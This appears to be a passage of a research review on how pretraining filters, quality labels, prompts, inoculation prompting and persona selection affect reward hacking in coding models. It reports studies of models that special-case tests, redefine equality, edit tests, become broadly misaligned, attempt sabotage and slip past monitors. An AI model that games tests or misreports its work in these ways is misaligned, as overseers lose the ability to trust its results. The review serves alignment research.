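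Timing mattered much less for the aligned examples. In tests without a system prompt, the rate after post-training was 15% when the researchers added 500 million tokens of these examples in the last 1% of training, and 13% when they spread about ten times as many throughout. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing pretrained model. The content of the examples mattered more. Public-domain stories rewritten to include good AI characters had much less effect than documents about the situations in the test, possibly because most of the words in a story are about something else.

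The lower rates persisted through further training on ordinary coding and multiple-choice data. But when the researchers fine-tuned the four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

These results are only indirect evidence about exploit rates. The models chose between two written options for each question, whereas a model working on a programming problem has to come up with the exploit itself. The researchers used no RL in post-training, and the Countdown models learned to cheat during RL. They also could not afford to repeat the pretraining runs, so some of the smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

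Critics of filtering text about AI expect it to reduce bad behavior at first but cause problems later. The filter removes most of what a model could learn about whether an AI's action is good or bad. If it also removes all discussion of reward hacking and the model still finds a hack during RL, the model will lack the context to recognize the hack as a mistake by the designers. It may then generalize from the reward in worse ways and correct itself less. A model that knows little about AI would also be poor at assisting with safety research and advising on AI policy. Some supporters of adding good examples accept much of this argument. They would keep the text and teach the model a persona distinct from the AIs described in it.

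### Teaching a model the hacks before RL

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, another Anthropic study (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), centers on what a hack means to the model. The researchers gave a pretrained model knowledge of hacks by training it on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then ran RL in coding environments from Anthropic's real training and measured how the model tended to behave. It learned to use the hacks and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, including attempts at sabotage.

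The hacks did not occur when Anthropic originally trained on these flawed environments, before the researchers supplied documents describing them. This seems encouraging for filtering. But the earlier model had also learned from web text, which includes manuals for Python and its testing tools, so it probably had most of the facts it needed. The documents may have worked mainly by making the hacks common enough in the model's attempts for RL to reinforce them.

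If so, a filter could help without removing the knowledge completely. Suppose a training run makes 100,000 attempts at tasks where a hack is possible. A hack with a probability of one in a million per attempt has about a 10% chance of turning up during the run, while one with a probability of one in 10,000 will turn up about ten times. The filter has to make the hack rare enough that RL is unlikely to encounter it, and the longer the training run, the rarer the hack has to be.

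In another version of the experiment, the researchers described the hacks in the prompt instead of in training documents. A pretraining filter cannot remove information that appears in the prompt. Coding agents can often read the test files and grading code, so they may learn about a weakness while doing the task.

The researchers found three effective remedies. The first was to stop the model from hacking during RL. The second was more varied safety training, since training on ordinary chat conversations had made the model behave well in conversation but not when it acted as an agent. The third was inoculation prompting, which presents the hack as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but it no longer became misaligned in other ways.

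Inoculation supports the critics' point that the effect of a reward depends on how the model understands the rewarded action. A model that knows nothing about reward hacking might not distinguish a permitted shortcut from a betrayal of the designer. But if the inoculated model keeps hacking the tests, ε stays high on those tasks, so the main problem for a quantilizer remains. Of the three remedies, only stopping the hacks during RL directly lowers ε.

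### Filtering dangerous knowledge

The best evidence that filtering can durably remove something from a model comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models the same size as Tice and colleagues'. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that is closely related to the dangerous kind.

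Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 scientific papers on the target subjects. In the second, a small ModernBERT classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, decides whether to remove each flagged document. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged, about 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in the later training stage, which used higher-quality data. The weak filter used the classifier only in that later training stage, which cut the removals there to 5.0%.

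Many WMDP-Bio questions are easy to guess from the wording of the answers, so the researchers dropped those that three other models could answer from the choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the weakly filtered one 34%. Guessing would score 25%, so weak filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. In a version of the test where models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models scored about as well as chance.

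The missing knowledge was also hard to add later. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on papers about the removed subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models remained substantially resistant. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. One of them, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. Its effect wore off quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning did not change the filtered models' scores.

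But the filtered models could still use the information when it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a nonexpert alone but trivial with the abstract of the right paper, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models prevented this, but none of the defenses worked against fine-tuning combined with the abstracts.

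How much of this would carry over to exploits depends on how much special knowledge the exploit needs. Storing the expected answer requires only an if-statement, and a filter that removed enough text to prevent it would leave a model that couldn't program. Redefining equality requires a particular Python feature, but the ordinary manual explains it for honest purposes. An exploit that relies on an obscure flaw in one testing tool is closer to the biology case, because only a few documents describe the flaw. Filtering might keep such exploits out of the base distribution, but they are probably a small share of the exploits models use.

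### Whether a model needs bad examples

Filtering may even make it harder for a developer to change a model's tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that filtered toxic or harmful text from the training data of smaller models. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to attack through their prompts than unfiltered ones. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behavior to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

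O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this explanation holds for tendencies but not for knowledge. Toxic language and willingness to help with a harmful request don't depend on precise facts, and a model can learn them from many kinds of text, while technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Their proposal fits the results of Tice and colleagues, where adding aligned examples that mentioned the bad option worked much better than removing bad examples.

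The evidence so far suggests that removing knowledge from pretraining data need not make later safety training harder. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous subjects and report that they could still align the resulting models on medical topics. This is weak evidence about exploits, because the hard part there is judging when an action is wrong. A model that has seen many discussions of bad shortcuts may be better at that judgment but also more able to produce the shortcuts.

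A quantilizer makes this trade-off less attractive. A developer who relies on the model to recognize exploits and refuse to write them needs it to understand them, but selection would amplify any exploits the model failed to refuse. She might instead use a filtered model to write the programs and a separate unfiltered model to check them, though none of these studies tested such a pair.

### Compute, labels and lost ability

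Filtering takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that using the two-stage filter throughout added 0.83% to the computation needed to train a model, and that the weak filter added 0.61%. These figures exclude the blocklist search, which ran on ordinary processors. About two thirds of the 0.83% went to a large language model that labeled documents and wrote extra training examples for the classifier.

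Filtering's share is larger when measured in hardware time. The full filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or about 2,900 GPU-hours, while training one model took about 15,600. Filtering therefore took almost a fifth as many GPU-hours as training, rather than 1%, presumably because much of the work did not keep the GPUs busy. Several training runs can use the same filtered data, and the share would shrink for a larger model, so compute is unlikely to stop a big developer from filtering for a topic.

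Labels are a bigger expense. O'Brien and colleagues started from expert-selected papers that came with the WMDP benchmark. Its creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models cost about $35,000. Even with good labels, the blocklist caught 98% of the target documents but also flagged many others. When the test included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the flagged documents were real targets. A recall of 98% would cut a 2% exploit rate to about 0.04%, which at q = 0.01 still allows exploits in up to 4% of outputs.

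Filtered models lost little general ability in these experiments. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model averaged 56.1% on four general benchmarks, and the filtered versions scored between 55.5% and 57.9%. Filtering is unlikely to improve general ability, so the higher scores suggest that differences of a point or two are ordinary variation between runs. Tice and colleagues' filtered model lost about one point on average over seven benchmarks, even though the filter had removed 9% of the text.

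Adding text lowered benchmark scores more than filtering did. The aligned examples reduced the average on the same seven benchmarks from 49% to 45% when the researchers spread them through training, and to 47% when they added them near the end. The largest drops were 11 points each, on a set of easy science questions and a test of physical common sense. Hu and colleagues' models also wrote fewer correct Python programs after training on either set of documents about reward hacking. For a quantilizer, fewer honest solutions also means that exploits make up a larger share of the top-scoring outputs.

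Rathi and Radford report that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduced medical ability by the same amount, with less loss of other abilities. Across models spanning two orders of magnitude in size, filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest token-filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Rathi and Radford labeled the tokens by examining features inside a language model, then trained small, inexpensive classifiers to reproduce the labels.

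Removing single tokens or lines is appealing for code because a long program may contain just one dishonest line, and a document filter would have to either discard the whole program or keep that line.

### Why exploits are harder to label than a topic

Whether a line of code is an exploit depends on what the program was supposed to do, whereas a biology paper is about viruses regardless of how people use it.

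Suppose a function decides whether a year is a leap year by checking whether it is divisible by four, after a special line that returns "no" for 1900. If the program only handles years from 1900 to 2099, the function is correct, because 1900 is the only year in that range that breaks the divisible-by-four rule. If the program has to handle any year, the same code is wrong for 1800 and 2100, and the programmer may have added the special line only because a test for 1900 was failing.

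To label suspicious code, a reviewer needs the specification and preferably the tests, and may still have to guess what the programmer intended. In pretraining text, the code is often in one document and the specification in another, or in a private message that never reached the web. Other suspicious actions are ambiguous in the same way. Programmers edit tests that are wrong, skip tests on systems where a feature doesn't exist, and replace a slow service with fixed answers so that they can test something else.

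Exploits are also hard to filter by vocabulary, because they mostly consist of the same words as other code. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist let about 92% of pretraining documents skip further checks, because ordinary pages seldom mention two specialized terms about viruses. A filter could search for pages that discuss cheating on tests, but those pages are different from programs that cheat, and they include the warnings and corrections that might teach a model to avoid cheating.

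Without a first stage that uses little compute, a capable model would have to check nearly every program. A judge reading the text once uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, whereas O'Brien and colleagues measured about eight for training. A judge as large as the model in training would therefore use about a quarter of the training compute, far more than the 0.83% for the biology filter. A 70-billion-parameter judge checking all the text for one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models would use about two and a half times as much compute as training the model. The developer could check only the code, but she would still need a strong judge. Checking demonstrations for SFT has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

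Suppose 100 out of 100,000 programs are exploits, and a judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest programs. It flags 90 exploits and 999 honest programs, so only about 8% of the programs it removes are exploits. Losing 1% of the honest programs at random would do little harm, but the judge would tend to remove programs with unusual special cases, which good programmers have to write. The general benchmarks in the biology experiments would not detect this loss.

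Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer trains with enough compute. This is encouraging for filtering out topics, but errors in labeling exploits are likely to be systematic. A judge will keep missing the most convincing cheats, and more compute would help the model learn them better.

Developers who can't label text reliably enough to delete it can keep the text and attach a quality score to it, so that a labeling error doesn't remove a good program. They can also write new examples, whose labels they know in advance. Tice and colleagues generated almost 15 million documents this way, without having to judge existing ones. For programming, the equivalent would be examples in which a programmer notices a way to fool the tests, explains why it would be wrong, and solves the problem or reports that she can't. In the Countdown task, such examples would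 be most useful on the puzzles that the demonstrator could not solve. However, they would teach only about the exploits that their writers thought of, and the web text would still contain other exploits.

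## Experiments that condition a model on a trustworthy persona

A developer who leaves exploits in the training text has to rely on a cue to keep them out of the outputs. How well the cue works depends on which authors it leads the model to imitate and how often those authors cheat.

### The exploit rate of a mixture

A pretrained model has learned from many kinds of author, and its continuation of a prompt is a mixture of what each kind would write next. Its exploit rate is the sum of the personas' own exploit rates, each weighted by the probability of that persona given the cue:

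ε(cue) = Σ P(persona | cue) × ε(persona).

Suppose honest authors wrote 80% of the programs in the training text and use exploits 0.1% of the time, while careless authors wrote the other 20% and use exploits 10% of the time. Without a cue, the exploit rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 2.1%. The developer then adds a cue that is nine times as likely to appear before an honest author's program as before a careless author's. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the author is honest rise from 4:1 to 36:1. The careless authors' share of the mixture falls to 2.7%, and the exploit rate falls to about 0.37%.

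Careless authors still write about three quarters of the remaining exploits, so selecting by proxy score raises their share of the outputs again. In the worst case at q = 0.01, 37% of the outputs the quantilizer keeps are exploits, and careless authors write about 29% of all the outputs it keeps, roughly ten times their share before selection.

A second cue of the same strength would lower the exploit rate to about 0.13% if it were independent of the first. The two are probably not independent, because a careless author who claims to follow good practice will often also claim to have tested the code. Even a perfect cue would leave the honest authors' own exploit rate of 0.1%, and at q = 0.01 exploits could still appear in up to 10% of outputs. To get below that, the developer would have to change what the honest persona writes.

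The probability that the transcript's author is careless also changes during a long task. A single exploit in the transcript raises it from 2.7% to about 74%, and raises the chance of an exploit at the next step from 0.37% to about 7.4%. A model that infers the author accurately would therefore tend to cheat in clusters.

### Asking for a good and capable person

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn also considers a version of his good-person prompt that asks for a "good and extremely capable person". He expects it to produce top-end human performance but also to raise the odds of a bad outcome. For example, the model might imitate a biologist whose very useful invention also happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

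The mixture shows another way such a request can go wrong. Suppose one honest author in 1,000 has results that look extremely capable, but one careless author in 100 does, because passing every test is easier for someone who cheats. A cue for impressive results then raises the odds of a careless author tenfold, and the exploit rate rises from 2.1% to about 7.2%. The cue's effect is much like that of selecting by proxy score, even though no such selection has happened yet.

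According to Jermyn, drawing many samples and keeping the best adds to the danger. The model may imitate biologists so capable that they probably don't exist, or a plausible but extremely capable biologist on the best day of her career. It may also imitate a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist, which Jermyn sees no sure way to avoid.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, in *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, discuss finer control over how much capability to request. A decision transformer predicts the reward of an output before producing it, so a user can ask for any level of reward. They point out that asking for a high reward this way amounts to using a quantilizer. If the model's predictions were exact, asking for a reward in the top 5% of those in its data (q = 0.05) would make no output more than 20 times as likely as it is under the base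 distribution, and the user would need one draw instead of many. But the user can also ask for a reward far above any the model has seen. In that case q is effectively zero, and there is no longer a limit on how much more likely an output can become.

Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that training on a reward will elicit the persona the developer intends. Rewarding helpful answers is equally consistent with a very helpful AI and with an AI pretending to be helpful. If both give the same answers during training, the reward doesn't change their relative odds.

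### Quality labels in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested cues that developers attach themselves. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the pretraining text, and the researchers put a marker for good or bad in front of it. When using the model, they started its output with the good marker. They trained small models on 3.3 billion tokens and compared this method, called conditional training, with ordinary pretraining and four alternatives: filtering out the lowest-scoring documents, penalizing the model for predicting bad text, and two methods that gave better text more weight.

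The models had to avoid toxic language, personal information, and violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide. The average toxicity score of the model's samples fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels, a factor of about 13. If that were an exploit rate, the reduction would offset 3.7 bits of extra selection. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat the labels on PEP 8.

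Filtering reduced ability more than labeling did, however. Korbak and colleagues roughly measured general capability by how far a model diverged from a much stronger reference model, and the filtered models diverged furthest on the personal information and PEP 8 tasks. The labeled models about matched ordinary pretraining on tests of language understanding. But on HumanEval, filtering did as well as labeling or better. With 100 attempts per problem, which is how a quantilizer would use a model, only filtering caught up with ordinary pretraining.

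The researchers also had another language model search for prompts that would bring out the bad behavior. Labels and filtering generally held up best, but every model's score for bad behavior kept rising through ten rounds of this search, with no sign of leveling off. This slightly weakens the case for filtering, whose main advantage over a cue is that it should work under every prompt.

Labels worked much better when they were present from the start of pretraining. Models pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned with them for up to 1.6 billion tokens scored worse. Tice and colleagues found that timing mattered less for their aligned examples, but those were documents about how an AI behaves, not labels on the rest of the training data.

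Exploits that the detector misses are labeled with the good marker. A model that followed the labels perfectly would therefore have the same exploit rate after the good marker as a model trained on filtered data. With a 2% starting rate and 90% recall, both rates would be about 0.2%.

Later work labels the circumstances that produced a text rather than the text itself. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) attaches a description of the evaluation to each training example, so that a model trained under weak oversight might generalize when the label describes stronger oversight. Its two experiments are small by design and offer only initial evidence.

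### How far instructions move cheating rates

The simplest cue is an ordinary instruction, and Zhong and colleagues measured its effect on models that had already been through RL. They started with 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest tasks, and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects. They made two impossible versions of each task, one by changing a single expected value in the tests and the other by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. The models could read and edit the tests and resubmit after a failure.

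The researchers tried four prompts on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which forbade editing the tests. The loosest also told the model to pass all the tests, and the next left that out. The third told the model that a correct program mattered more than passing a flawed test. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flaw. With either of the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time. Performance on the original, solvable tasks showed no statistically significant difference across the four prompts.

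The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where stricter wording helped less than letting the model end the attempt by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for human attention.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose to strict prompt | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Loose to strict prompt | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Loose to strict prompt | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
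| Loose to strict prompt | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to flag had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The pattern in this table would have been hard to predict from the wording of the prompts, which is a good reason to measure a cue on the model and kind of task where it will be used.

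A quantilizer would undo most of these gains on tasks like these, where only exploits pass the tests. If the tests supply the proxy score, flagging a task scores no better than failing it. At GPT-5's best exploit rate of 1%, 100 samples would include an exploit 63% of the time, and the quantilizer would return it. To keep the quantilizer from discarding flags, a designer would have to score them as highly as passes. The model would then often give up, and the designer would have to explain this to users.

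Zhong and colleagues also varied the models' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut cheating to nearly zero, because a model can't hard-code answers it hasn't seen, but it also hurt performance on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing them, but models could still special-case the tests or redefine equality. More rounds of feedback raised cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models, and raised the honest pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

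The benchmark also suggests how well a detector could label exploits. Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where some programs included backward compatibility as a justification for a wrong result. At 65% recall, a label or filter would lower a 2% exploit rate only to about 0.7%.

### How training selects a persona

An instruction can only select among personas the model already has, whereas further training changes how likely each one is. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an account of this in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog. In their account, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. To predict a training example's effect, they ask what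 sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. Training should make the Assistant more like that character.

This would explain emergent misalignment, since a person who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than most to be malicious. If the mixture starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the author is honest, and a careless author is 100 times as likely as an honest one to write an exploit, a single exploit shifts the odds to 25 to 1 that the author is careless. If the prompt had asked for the exploit, both authors would have written it, and the odds would have stayed at 4 to 1 that the author is honest.

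Real training need not follow Bayes' rule. Hubinger and colleagues cite a proof that RL with a KL penalty approaches a Bayesian update of the pretrained model, and that a weaker penalty gives a stronger update. A commenter on their post suspects that developers use a penalty so weak that each example counts as if the model had seen it 50 times. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They leave open whether the model has goals of its own behind the characters it simulates, in which case we could infer little about the rest of the system from a trustworthy persona.

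### Requesting the exploit during training

Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies in the RL experiments above, applies this idea by requesting the flaw only during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested it in SFT. In the paper's coding experiment, every training answer hardcoded a test's expected result, and the prompts included an instruction to write code that worked only on the given test case.

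Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B, a pretrained model, on these answers and counted a solution as correct only if it also passed two hidden tests. Models trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems than models trained without it. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems than it had before training, although its training data contained only exploits. They suggest that the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow a request from those answers.

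They also give a formula for how well an instruction should work. After training, the rate at which the model shows the flaw under ordinary prompts should rise by k(T − E), where T is the rate at which the training answers show the flaw, E is the rate at which the untrained model shows it when given the instruction, and k measures how fully the effect of training carries over from prompts with the instruction to ordinary ones. Suppose every training answer is an exploit, the model's ordinary exploit rate starts at 3%, and k is 1. An instruction that already brings out exploits 95% of the time would leave the final rate at about 8%, while one that brings them out 60% of the time would leave it at 43%. Without an instruction, the rate would rise to 100%.

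In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was mostly close to 1. In four other experiments, instructions that brought out the flaw more strongly also tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The formula failed for Qwen-2-7B, where no instruction made the untrained model cheat but several still protected it.

The results of later studies depend on what the researchers wanted the model to do instead:

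- *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Two of them had been through alignment pretraining, which had not made them any less susceptible.
- *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that agree with users' false claims. Inoculation rarely taught them to correct the claim, which is harder than not endorsing it.

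In coding, this second problem arises when a model has stopped cheating on a hard task but still can't solve it. Honest solutions remain as rare as before, and a quantilizer will select whatever exploits are left.

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In an experiment on sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Their preliminary tests suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Two of the six models they checked became more willing to misbehave when a prompt asked them to, so the method can make misuse easier.

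### Cues that bring the behavior back

Inoculation teaches a model to behave one way with the instruction and another way without it. *Countdown-Code* found that models hacked at nearly 100% with the instruction and almost never without it. The exploit rate that matters for a quantilizer is therefore the rate under the prompts users actually write, some of which will resemble the instruction.

*Conditional misalignment* found that a prompt can trigger misalignment even when it only loosely resembles the training prompt. The paper fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting model behaved well with no system prompt but gave misaligned answers when told that it was a truth-seeking AI. The truth-seeking prompt had no such effect on GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning or after fine-tuning on secure code.

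Instructions opposite to those used in training can also trigger the trained behavior. In another experiment, models were trained on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters, though the rates varied widely between training runs. A coding prompt that says not to special-case the tests might therefore bring out special-casing in a model that was inoculated against it, but the paper did not test this.

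These models learned from answers that another system had written, whereas in RL a model learns from its own. To approximate RL, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. When given the exact training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt had no effect on the version trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

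Part of inoculation's apparent success may come from the difference between the training and test prompts. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven setups and found that a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can tie whatever the model learns to that prompt, so wanted traits weaken along with unwanted ones when the model is used without it. Wichers and colleagues had checked for this by training with unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, which worked much worse than asking for the exploit. The content of the instruction therefore matters, but using no instruction as the baseline will overstate how much.

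Riché and Warncke reduced the problem by varying the wording of the instruction. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues attribute both the triggers and the weakened good traits to using one prompt for all the training data. In *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting*, Gautam and Shah (2026) report that another round of training, to make the model respond consistently with or without a cue, reduces the misalignment with little downside.

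### Why inoculation runs against filtering

Filtering removes exploits from the training data, while inoculation requires exploits in the data, each paired with a request that explains it. An inoculated model has therefore been trained to produce many exploits and should avoid them only when the prompt doesn't ask for them.

Inoculation has the large advantage of needing no detector. A single sentence can cover every example in the data, including the convincing exploits that a filter would miss. But the developer must know the behavior well enough to describe it. For example, a sentence about stored answers may do little against a program that redefines equality.

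The two methods could work together, with the filter removing the exploits it can find and the instruction covering the rest. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance on the intended tasks when they added the instruction to clean data, although in one setting the model became worse at following instructions in general. Even with both methods, a request could still trigger exploits from the base distribution. That may be acceptable for a single programming problem with a fixed prompt, but an agent reads files, error messages and other people's comments as it works, and any of these could contain something that resembles the request.

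### Documents about good AIs that cheat

Developers might also change the personas themselves by writing new text about an AI that hacks its rewards but is otherwise good. An online post from May 2026, *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, proposes this and calls it inoculation pretraining. The post argues that good AIs and evil AIs are both common in pretraining text, but good AIs that exploit a faulty reward are very rare, so an evil persona is the likelier explanation when a model hacks during RL.

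The argument depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the last two personas. Suppose that after instruction training the evil persona has a probability of 1% and the good-but-hacking one 0.1%, and that both hack equally often. Once the model has hacked enough to rule out the persona that never cheats, it is 91% likely to be playing the evil one. If new documents raised the good-but-hacking persona to 10%, that figure would fall to about 9%.

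The post argues for trying this because ordinary inoculation leaves some of the problem in place. It cites MacDiarmid and colleagues' inoculated models, which stayed somewhat misaligned, and Claude Opus 4.6, which it says Anthropic probably trained with inoculation prompting and which still hacks impossible tasks. The post also warns that the documents could make hacking more salient, so that the model hacks earlier and more often in RL, becomes less capable, and also hacks in ordinary use. The documents might also have little effect in situations unlike those they describe.

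One commenter worried that a good AI that hacks might be more likely to end up scheming than one trained to resist hacking. The author replied that developers would still train models to resist, with the documents as a fallback. Another commenter, whose team includes most of the people behind *Alignment Pretraining*, reported modestly positive results from a similar method. The team did not consider that method ready for production.

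Jose and Stastny (2026) have since run something close to the proposed experiment in *Shallow Beliefs*, with discouraging results. They wrote about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) presenting reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these and an equal share of ordinary text. They then ran RL on the 103 impossible LiveCodeBench problems, with hints in the prompt about how to cheat.

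The documents seemed to work at first, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates, and judged its own hacked answers more favorably. But it also learned to hack sooner, after 10 to 15 training steps in nearly every run, and became more misaligned. Runs with the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 on an average of ten misalignment measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague to expand its own role, while runs that learned to hack without them scored 0.25 to 0.36. An inoculation prompt during RL kept the score about as low as in models that never learned to hack, although Jose and Stastny note that an earlier replication by other researchers found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

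They attribute the failure to the difference between forming an association and overriding one. As a check, they wrote another 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, a link the original model did not have. After RL, the model trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers. By contrast, the link between cheating and bad character was already in the pretraining text, and the new documents may have strengthened it.

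The experiment used one model and one RL environment, and it added the documents after pretraining. Pretraining from scratch on such text, as the post proposed, might do better, and so might documents about the environment's specific hacks. Even where inoculation succeeded, though, the exploit rate rose, which is bad for a quantilizer. The RL runs that learned to hack ended up hacking nearly every time, and the inoculation prompt reduced only the other misbehavior that came with hacking. In Carey's terms, inoculation may lower the harm done per exploit, but it leaves exploits so common that no value of q can make them rare.

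## Experiments in which exploits return after filtering

Even if a filter removed every exploit from the training data, the trained model could still produce exploits, because it learns from everything else in the remaining examples and may be trained further afterward. In several experiments, exploits returned after researchers removed them, or the worst of them, from the data.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

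Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simple coding problems with tests attached. One test in each problem was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing the faulty one. The researchers told the model to make sure its program passed, even if that meant special-casing, and it did so in 28% of its answers. They then sampled ten answers per problem, used a language model as a judge to discard the exploits, and kept one honest answer at random. They also searched by hand and removed two or three special-cased programs that the judge had missed.

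The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these honest answers with the instruction deleted from the prompt. Its exploit rate on new problems from the same source rose significantly above its starting level. When they kept the instruction during training, the rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest answers. Training without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on only exploits.

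The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each program. The model mentioned the tests in half of the kept examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was incorrect in 20%. One problem asked for the smallest of three integers, and a faulty test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition to pass the test but wrote a program that returned the true minimum, so the filter kept the example.

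With the instruction gone, nothing in the prompt explains why the author is thinking about special cases. The mixture of authors from the discussion of personas shows how this could raise the exploit rate. In that mixture, 80% of authors are honest and use exploits 0.1% of the time, while 20% are careless and use them 10% of the time. Suppose that an honest author's reasoning dwells on passing the tests in 5% of programs and a careless author's in 50%. A program without an exploit is about equally likely from either author (99.9% against 90%), so it barely changes the odds, but the reasoning is ten times as likely from a careless one. Together, the program and the reasoning move the odds from 4 to 1 that the author is honest to about 9 to 4 that he is careless, and the predicted exploit rate rises from 2.1% to about 7%. By the same logic, the effect should be the opposite when the training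 prompt is more permissive than the one that produced the answers, which is roughly how inoculation prompting works.

The answers might also have carried a trace of the cheating instruction that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up. The researchers tested this by training other OpenAI models on the same answers. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had started with high rates. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it. A trace specific to GPT-4o-mini can't explain that, although it may explain why the effect was strongest in that model.

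A commenter suggested that the filter had skewed the data. If it mostly removes problems where cheating is tempting, the remaining examples show a model talking about cheating where cheating would be pointless. Drawing ten answers per problem weakens this objection, because a problem on which the model cheats 90% of the time still has a 65% chance of yielding at least one honest answer. The commenter also predicted that removing the examples that state an intention to pass the tests would at least halve the effect in other base models. Another commenter expected cheating to fall again with much longer training on honest answers. Both predictions seem plausible, and either, if correct, would make the problem easier to manage.

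The researchers tried only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say the mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack their rewards today. But the setup is close to ordinary practice, because developers often generate training data with one prompt and then train on it with another. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay on how AI behavior carries over from one generation of models to the next, cites the result as evidence that habits can pass through reasoning even after a developer has filtered the outcomes.

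### Habits that pass through clean-looking data

A filter that also checked the reasoning would have caught much of this, but in subliminal learning the text may contain nothing for a filter to detect. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They gave a teacher model a trait, had it generate unrelated material such as number sequences, and removed anything that referred to the trait. A student model trained on the rest still acquired the trait.

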